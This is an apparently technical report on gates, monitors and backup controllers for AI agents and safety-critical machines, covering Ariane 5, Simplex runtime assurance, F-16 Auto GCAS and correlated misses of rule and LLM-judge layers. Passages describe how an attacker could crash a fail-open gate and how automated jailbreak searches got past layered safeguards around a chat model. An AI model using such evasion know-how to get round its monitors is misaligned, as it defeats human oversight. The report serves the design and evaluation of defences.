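If 1 per cent of calls are forbidden, failing open does less harm than failing closed as long as a miss is less than 99 times as bad as a false block. That may well be true for airline bookings, where Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open gates. But a fatal overdose is far worse than 99 delayed pump changes, especially if a nurse can set the pump by hand in the meantime.

The calculation also assumes that outages and forbidden calls are independent, but an attacker who finds an input that crashes the gate can put the forbidden action in the same input. *p* is then close to 1, so a fail-open gate gives almost no protection.

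### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after the main engine received its ignition command. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the fault began in the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement and send them to the main computer. One unit was active and the other was a running spare with identical hardware and software.

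1. A routine in each unit converted a number related to horizontal velocity from floating-point form to an integer. The number was too large for the integer, so the conversion raised an error.
2. The code had no protection around that conversion. The specification covered any such error: the unit had to report the failure, store the details in memory and shut down its processor.
3. The spare stopped 36.7 seconds after the ignition command. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason.
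4. The active unit sent diagnostic information as it failed, and the main computer read this as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart at 39 seconds.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. Partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent, they left the other three unprotected, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on the older Ariane 4, which used nearly the same unit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit with that trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software in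 place of the real units.

The routine served no purpose when it failed. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running after liftoff so that a countdown halted at the last moment could restart quickly. Ariane launches had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would match.

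Lions writes that the error was "detected, but inappropriately handled", and that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Both units were still healthy and could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. A rocket cannot fly safely without that information, and a unit could not restart in flight because its orientation was too hard to recalculate.

Shutting down made sense for random hardware faults, which were the failures the designers had in mind. If each of two units has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, both fail in about 1 flight in 1,000,000. But a software error will make both units fail together if they run the same code on nearly the same input, so the spare adds almost no protection.

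The remedies listed in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include never letting a sensor stop sending best-effort data and, where feasible, confining errors to the task in which they occur. If the designers had confined errors this way, the alignment routine could have stopped while the rest of the unit kept running.

Something close to the fourth step in the sequence can happen in agent software. If a gate reports a refusal by returning −1 from a function that normally returns a rate, a later step may treat −1 as a rate. Raising an error avoids this, as long as the harness clearly marks the refusal when passing it to the model.

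### Handing over to a backup controller

Runtime assurance is the engineering of systems that have to keep running after a refusal. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has four parts:

- The main controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network or a human pilot.
- The monitor tracks the state of the system and what the main controller is doing.
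- The backup controller is simple and performs worse, but engineers can verify it.
- The switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the machine.

Unlike Ariane's spare unit, which ran the same software as the active one, a Simplex backup runs different, simpler software, so one bug is less likely to make both the main system and the backup fail. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that also separates the neural network from the monitor and backup inside one computer. The network runs under an ordinary operating system such as Linux, while the monitor and backup run in an isolated area that a fault or attack on the Linux side should not reach. The backup can also take over if the network's answer arrives too late.

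The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues define two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The safe set is the subset of those states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car traveling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

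### When the monitor has to brake

Consider a car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s each second, and they take effect 0.1 seconds after the monitor's command. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a* = 20 × 0.1 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not reached the wall. The safe set contains those in which the wall is at least *d* away, so at this speed the monitor must act by 42 metres.

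| Distance to the wall at the braking command | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 m | Stops 8 m short |
| 42 m | Stops just at the wall |
| 41 m | Hits the wall at about 3 m/s |
| 30 m | Hits the wall at about 11 m/s |

A gate that refused only commands that would hit the wall immediately would act far too late.

In practice the monitor checks at intervals, so it has to predict where the car will be at the next check. In a simple procedure from Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor calculates the state that the main controller's command would lead to, and allows the command if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.

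Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the car is 44.5 metres from the wall. If the main controller commands a constant speed, the car will be 42.5 metres away at the next check and will need 42 metres to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the main controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car will be just under 42.5 metres away, but at 20.3 m/s it will need about 43.2 metres to stop, so the monitor brakes instead.

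The monitor brakes at the right distance only if the figures used to calculate that distance are accurate. On a wet road where the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the car needs 52 metres to stop. If the monitor still waits until the car is 42 metres from the wall, the car will hit it at about 9 m/s. Engineers therefore add a buffer, but a bigger buffer makes the monitor brake more often when the car would have been safe anyway.

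The switching rule must also set when the main controller regains control. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is safe again. Near the boundary, this could make the car alternate rapidly between braking and accelerating, which is uncomfortable and wears out parts. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each works well alone. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a much larger margin or a person's approval.

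### The F-16 that recovered itself

The F-16 dive mentioned at the start of this report happened over Arizona on 5 May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover, and a recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude, but the student was unconscious and could not respond.

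The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) follows the Simplex pattern, with the pilot as the main controller. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares that path with stored terrain data plus a buffer. If the path would touch the ground, it starts the recovery. This means it does not need a map of every safe state. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify this single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognised it from their own training.

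The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. If a subsystem it relies on has failed, Auto GCAS must not take over. It is fail-open in this report's terms, because the pilot's commands then go through unchecked. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with bad navigation data, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A fail-closed gate can refuse a payment and take no other action, but a backup controller has to act, and may act wrongly.

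The second requirement is to avoid false alarms. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that Auto GCAS should act only within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or switch the system off.

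Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. Neither page is dated, so the true figures may now be higher. The counts leave out unnecessary recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they show that it saves lives but not how often it errs. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

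More militaries are adopting such systems. The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* of September 2026. Israel has signed a contract to equip its F-16s with a similar system, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* of 2 December 2026.

Taiwan's upgraded F-16s had not yet received Auto GCAS when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. A month earlier, another pilot had passed out, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a colleague's radio calls woke him. But a former instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

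### Backups for software agents

Few software agents have anything as dependable as a pull-up manoeuvre. The nearest equivalent is often a way to undo an action, but the action is recoverable only if the undo will still work afterwards. The backups at PocketOS did not meet this condition because they were in the deleted volume, while Railway's later 48-hour delay would have met it. A gate could apply this rule by allowing the agent to delete only data that has a separate, tested copy.

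For the infusion pump, a backup might hold the last rate a nurse confirmed and sound an alarm. It could not simply stop the pump, because some patients would be harmed without the drug. Choosing the backup is a medical decision as well as a programming one, and the right choice may differ from drug to drug.

### The cost of a cautious monitor

A monitor can prevent every collision by stopping the car whenever anything is nearby, but the car may never reach its destination. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measures this tradeoff in a driving simulator. It builds on an earlier design in which a simple, verified detector uses laser measurements to find obstacles that the car's neural network missed. The detector cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car brakes for some obstacles that are not in its way.

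In the new design, the monitor also uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane and only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The researchers made the neural network miss a stationary obstacle and ran each version ten times:

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
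|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cautious monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor with lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No version hit the obstacle in the next lane. In the first test, both monitors prevented every collision, but the car still never finished the route, because a run ended once emergency braking stopped the car.

The improvement comes at a price, since the monitor now relies partly on the network it is supposed to check. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee survives if the lane estimate is correct and does not depend on the obstacle detector. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. If both functions fail at once, though, the new monitor is riskier than the old one. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action by itself, *f*₂ the same chance for an obstacle fault that nothing catches,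 and *f*₃ the chance that a lane fault also misleads the monitor. With both functions faulty, the chance of an unsafe action is:

| | Formula | If *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.8, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious monitor | *f*₁ | 10% |
| Monitor with lane estimates | *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂*f*₃ | 46% |
| No monitor | *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂ | 82% |

The values in the last column are invented. The tests were run on the assumption that the lane estimates were correct, so they did not measure the risk of incorrect estimates. That risk may matter in practice because a single network produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so one bad input could corrupt both.

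Bansal and colleagues also tried sending the reason for a refusal back to the planning software before the monitor takes over. The monitor reports the obstacle it has found, the planner proposes a new path, and the monitor checks that path too. If the new path is also unsafe, the monitor applies the brakes. With this method, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs in a second simulator. JevAct also lets its agent revise, but executes the last proposal without checking it.

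## Combining gates with other protective layers

A backup controller takes over only if the monitor detects a problem. The pump gate is similarly limited because it doesn't stop harmful actions that its rule permits or that bypass the gate. High-assurance systems therefore add other protection before and after the gate.

### Seven layers around the infusion pump

For the invented hospital, a full stack might look like this:

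| Layer | What could still go wrong without it | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | The assistant often proposes forbidden rates | Makes such proposals rare |
| Schema validation | The model writes the rate as "six" | Rejects the malformed call |
| Gate | A well-formed call asks for 6 ml per hour when the limit is 4 | Refuses the call |
| Limited credentials | The assistant contacts the pump through another program, so the gate never runs | The pump's server rejects the request, because the assistant's account has no pump password |
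| Human approval | A call asks for 3 ml per hour, which is within the limit, but the patient has become very drowsy | A nurse at the bedside says no |
| Physical limits | The prescription contains a typing error and a tired nurse approves a dangerous rate | The syringe holds only 20 ml, so the pump cannot deliver more |
| Recovery | The patient gets too much morphine anyway | An alarm detects slow breathing, and staff give naloxone, a drug that reverses morphine |

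An agent that handles only data needs the same layers in another form. A delay on deletions or a spending cap at the bank limits the damage a bad output can do, as the syringe does. Tested backups can restore lost data, much as naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose.

The automatic checks come before the nurse because they take milliseconds and a nurse's attention is scarce. Credentials and the syringe limit what any call can do without inspecting it, so they still work when every rule about calls is wrong.

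### Multiplying the miss rates

People often justify layers with a multiplication. If each layer *i* misses a share *m*ᵢ of forbidden actions, and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ,

as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Two layers that each miss 5 per cent would together miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

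Now suppose that some shared cause, such as a wrong entry in a database, defeats both layers in 2 per cent of cases. Each layer still misses 5 per cent overall. In the other 98 per cent of cases the layers fail independently, each with some probability *q*:

0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.05, so *q* = 0.03 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0306.

Both layers miss whenever the shared cause is present, and sometimes by coincidence when it is absent:

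0.02 + 0.98*q*² ≈ 0.02 + 0.0009 = 0.0209.

The joint miss rate is about 2.1 per cent, more than eight times the 0.25 per cent obtained by multiplying the two layers' miss rates. Testing either layer alone would not reveal this, because each still misses exactly 5 per cent.

A third layer with the same weakness would lower the joint miss rate only to 2.003 per cent, while three independent layers would lower it to 0.0125 per cent. Halving how often the shared weakness occurs helps much more than adding such a layer. If it affects 1 per cent of cases and each layer still misses 5 per cent, two layers jointly miss about 1.2 per cent.

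Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for two layers tested on the same inputs:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' own miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The 2 per cent shared cause corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a correlated second layer is still useful if it blocks anything that the first lets through. It is just worth less than the multiplication suggests.

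### Where shared failures come from

The layers may all depend on one policy document. If the hospital's handbook gives a maximum dose with the decimal point in the wrong place, the prompt, the gate and the nurse's checklist can all repeat the error. Having separate programmers work from the document doesn't fully solve this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently from a common specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

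Language models have this problem too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a study in which Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. If the hospital uses the same model as both agent and judge, their errors are likely to overlap even more, because whatever led the agent to confuse milligrams with millilitres may also lead the judge to accept the result.

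A third source is shared data. Suppose someone enters a patient's weight as 80 kg instead of 8. The gate calculates its limit from that weight, and the approval screen shows the nurse the same weight. Human approval then adds little protection unless the nurse looks at the patient. Shared equipment creates the same problem, as with Ariane's identical units or PocketOS's backups, which were stored in the same volume as the data.

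Separate sources reduce these overlaps. The gate could use the doctor's prescription while the pump uses its own table of maximum doses, which a pharmacist maintains. But the sources sometimes conflict even when the action is fine, and each conflict can cause a false block.

### Rules and judges on the same 560 actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often gates for agents' tool calls fail together. The test set has 1,119 written-out actions, including 560 that a gate should block. One layer is a list of 174 text patterns, a cruder gate than the pump's because it checks only the text of the proposed action. The other four layers are learned judges: three Claude models and GPT-5.5.

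| Pair | Each layer's own misses | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the measured joint rate:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, *n* is 2.06.

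Using judges from different companies hardly helped. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek judge, tested on 431 of the forbidden actions, were together equivalent to 1.26 layers. Part of the overlap may arise because some actions are hard for any judge to classify. Yang could not determine how much, and estimates range from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang added either the rules or a fourth judge to each possible group of three judges. The rules caught 17 to 28 forbidden actions that the three judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Yang also extended the rules with a set for cloud computing, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But the extended rules caught nothing that the old rules and three judges together had missed, because the judges already caught those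 cases.

These counts, and the figure for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, treat a referral to a person as a miss. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 forbidden actions to a person, and counting all of those as caught would lower its miss rate from 9.8 to 1.4 per cent. The true benefit depends on what the person does, which Yang did not test.

The good result for rules and judges is also less certain than it looks. The data did not pass Yang's planned statistical test for independence, so the study found no clear link between the errors but did not rule one out. The rules and the test actions came from the same project. The basic rules were not written for cloud-computing actions and missed 52.9 per cent there, compared with about 6 per cent elsewhere. Every layer missed most cases in another team's collection of risky shell commands, and the errors of the rule-and-judge pairs were about midway between complete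 overlap and independence.

These tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the gates. A real attacker could search for an action that both layers allow, and the joint miss rate on ordinary test cases is weak evidence of how hard that search would be.

### Layers under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an attacker that knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old chat model with weak protection of its own, and ran an automated search for prompts that would get harmful answers. The test involved no tool calls, so its results apply more to judges and filters than to a gate like the pump's.

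With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time. A guard model, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, reduced this to 3 per cent. Another safeguard reduced it to 65 per cent, and the other five made no clear difference. A second kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19 per cent of the time.

Most of the protection therefore came from one layer, and its strength depended on the attack. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to compare, the full stack let through more attacks than the researchers had predicted from tests of single layers. Much of the overlap in what the safeguards missed came from harmful requests that easily got past any of them. The researchers did not find a special weakness shared by any particular pair.

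### What evidence a gate needs

The result of the multiplication is only as accurate as the figure for each layer, so someone has to show that the gate works. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that engineers not make the model the trusted core of a machine. They recommend concentrating formal proof on the parts whose correct behaviour can be stated exactly, and connecting the model to those parts through explicit interfaces. In their design, the model only helps with perception and planning, and a Simplex arrangement protects the machine while it runs.

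The pump gate's own code is short enough to review line by line, but the review must also cover the JSON parser, the lock and the prescription database that the gate relies on. Testing can't replace this review when the required failure rate is very low. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

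A proof also has to be about the right rule, and a person still has to check that it is. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

The gate also needs to be independent of the AI it checks. The hospital should keep the gate out of the agent's reach, and if a model helped write a rule, the hospital should test that rule on cases the model did not produce.

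Fault injection means breaking parts of a system on purpose to find out how the rest responds. For the pump gate, the tests might include these:

| Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| The prescription database goes offline | The gate refuses the call and alerts a nurse |
| The database returns yesterday's prescription | The gate refuses the call because the record is too old |
| The gate crashes while it holds the lock | The pump keeps its old rate, and the lock is free again within seconds |
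| The pump changes its rate but the confirmation gets lost | The harness reports an unknown outcome |

The gate code shown earlier would fail the second test because it never checks a prescription's age. Ordinary tests with a working database would not reveal this.

For each decision, the log should record the proposed call, the facts the gate used, the version of the rule and the result. If the gate uses a learned judge, the log should also record the exact version of the model that responded. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of judgements, but the provider answered 50 of them with Opus 4.8. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each response.

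Measured rates can change even when the recorded version stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 6 of 379 permitted actions in one of Yang's collections and on 76 in another, which used different prompts and a different delivery method. The hospital would have to measure its judge in its own set-up.

Published results cannot replace these measurements. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, which means further studies would probably produce very different figures.

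Misses are harder to count than false blocks because nobody complains about them. The hospital could have a pharmacist review a random sample of the calls the gate allowed, and it could send known forbidden calls to a dummy pump. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.25 per cent, it would need to test 1,197 representative forbidden calls without a miss. Yang's 560 would be too few even if the layers had caught every one.

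### Standards and regulators

Safety standards already provide for a simple component that limits a complex one. ASTM F3269 covers the use of run-time assurance to bound complex functions in aircraft, the approach behind the Simplex architecture. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, grades safety functions by how reliable they must be. A designer can assign a higher grade to the gate than to the AI only after showing that the two are sufficiently independent. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

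In a paper for other aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes that AI-based tools may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its use) if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

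This would not automatically exempt an AI system behind a gate, because the statement concerns tools that approved organisations use, not AI that flies an aircraft. A gate also rarely verifies an output fully. The pump gate checks that a rate is within the prescription, but not that it is right for the patient.

EASA's detailed AI requirements are still drafts:

- **Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (draft).** EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.
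- **Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (draft).** EASA (2026) published this guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends earlier guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a distance or absent.

If nobody is present, the stack loses its human approval layer, and the gate and backup controller have to do more. EASA warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It also asks for training, alerts, a way to override the system and a role that a person can realistically carry out.

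*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists the four parts of EASA's framework: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and AI safety risk mitigation. A gate would probably count mainly as risk mitigation, so the developer would still need evidence about the AI itself.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply directly to medical devices, but they apply to civil aviation mostly through aviation law. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties for AI used as a safety component in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

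### When a hard stop delays treatment

Critics can argue that more layers make a system worse. Each layer interrupts legitimate work and adds code that can fail, and people may take less care because they expect another layer to catch their mistakes.

The arithmetic supports the point about interruptions. A forbidden action gets through only if every layer misses it, but a permitted action fails if any one layer blocks it. If two layers each block 5 per cent of permitted actions independently, together they block

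1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975,

or 9.75 per cent. If they always blocked the same permitted actions, the figure would be only 5 per cent. Layers that make different mistakes therefore reduce misses but increase false blocks.

Combined safeguards can refuse more harmless requests than tests of each safeguard alone would predict. From such tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that their stack would refuse 60 per cent of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83 per cent. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt, so the others receive different input than they did in the individual tests.

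Hospitals have long dealt with too many warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Making an alert slightly more insistent may not help. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that clinicians had to answer when they prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner, with certain painkillers. It did no better than an ordinary passive alert.

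Brian Strom's team also tried something close to a gate, a "nearly hard stop" on orders combining warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together, the drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. The system blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either this block or the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened.

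According to Penn Medicine, where Strom worked, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2 per cent of alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5 per cent in the other group. But four of the hard-stop group's 194 alerts, or roughly one in fifty, delayed one of the drugs for a patient who needed it. The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months, although none of the four patients came to harm.

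The same board had at first rejected the trial for the opposite reason, believing the hard stop so obviously effective that it would be unethical to withhold it from the control group. That is fairly direct evidence of false confidence in a protective layer. The trial's main measure of success would not have corrected that confidence, because it counted a clinician giving up on a necessary drug as a desired response.

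The trial is weak evidence against hard stops in general, since it tested one rule and recorded only four delays. The rule also had real exceptions, because some of the about 300 patients a year who still receive both drugs at the two hospitals do so for good reasons, such as treatment for HIV. A pharmacist at the hospitals now calls the prescriber about the combination, so someone can judge the exception quickly.

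How often a hard stop appears may also matter. TechTarget quotes a review of hard-stop alerts in which one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of the alerts to their rarity. The reviewers recommend assessing possible harms and involving users throughout the design.

Before adding a layer and its complexity, the hospital can similarly measure how many forbidden calls the layer catches that the existing ones miss, and how many permitted calls it newly blocks. Yang's extra cloud rules would fail the first part of this test in a stack that already had three judges, even though they improved the rule layer's results when it was measured alone.

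A doctor who wants a rate above the prescription can quickly get past the infusion pump's hard stop by changing the prescription. A rule against combining two drugs has no such exception unless the hospital provides one, such as a pharmacist who can be reached at any hour.
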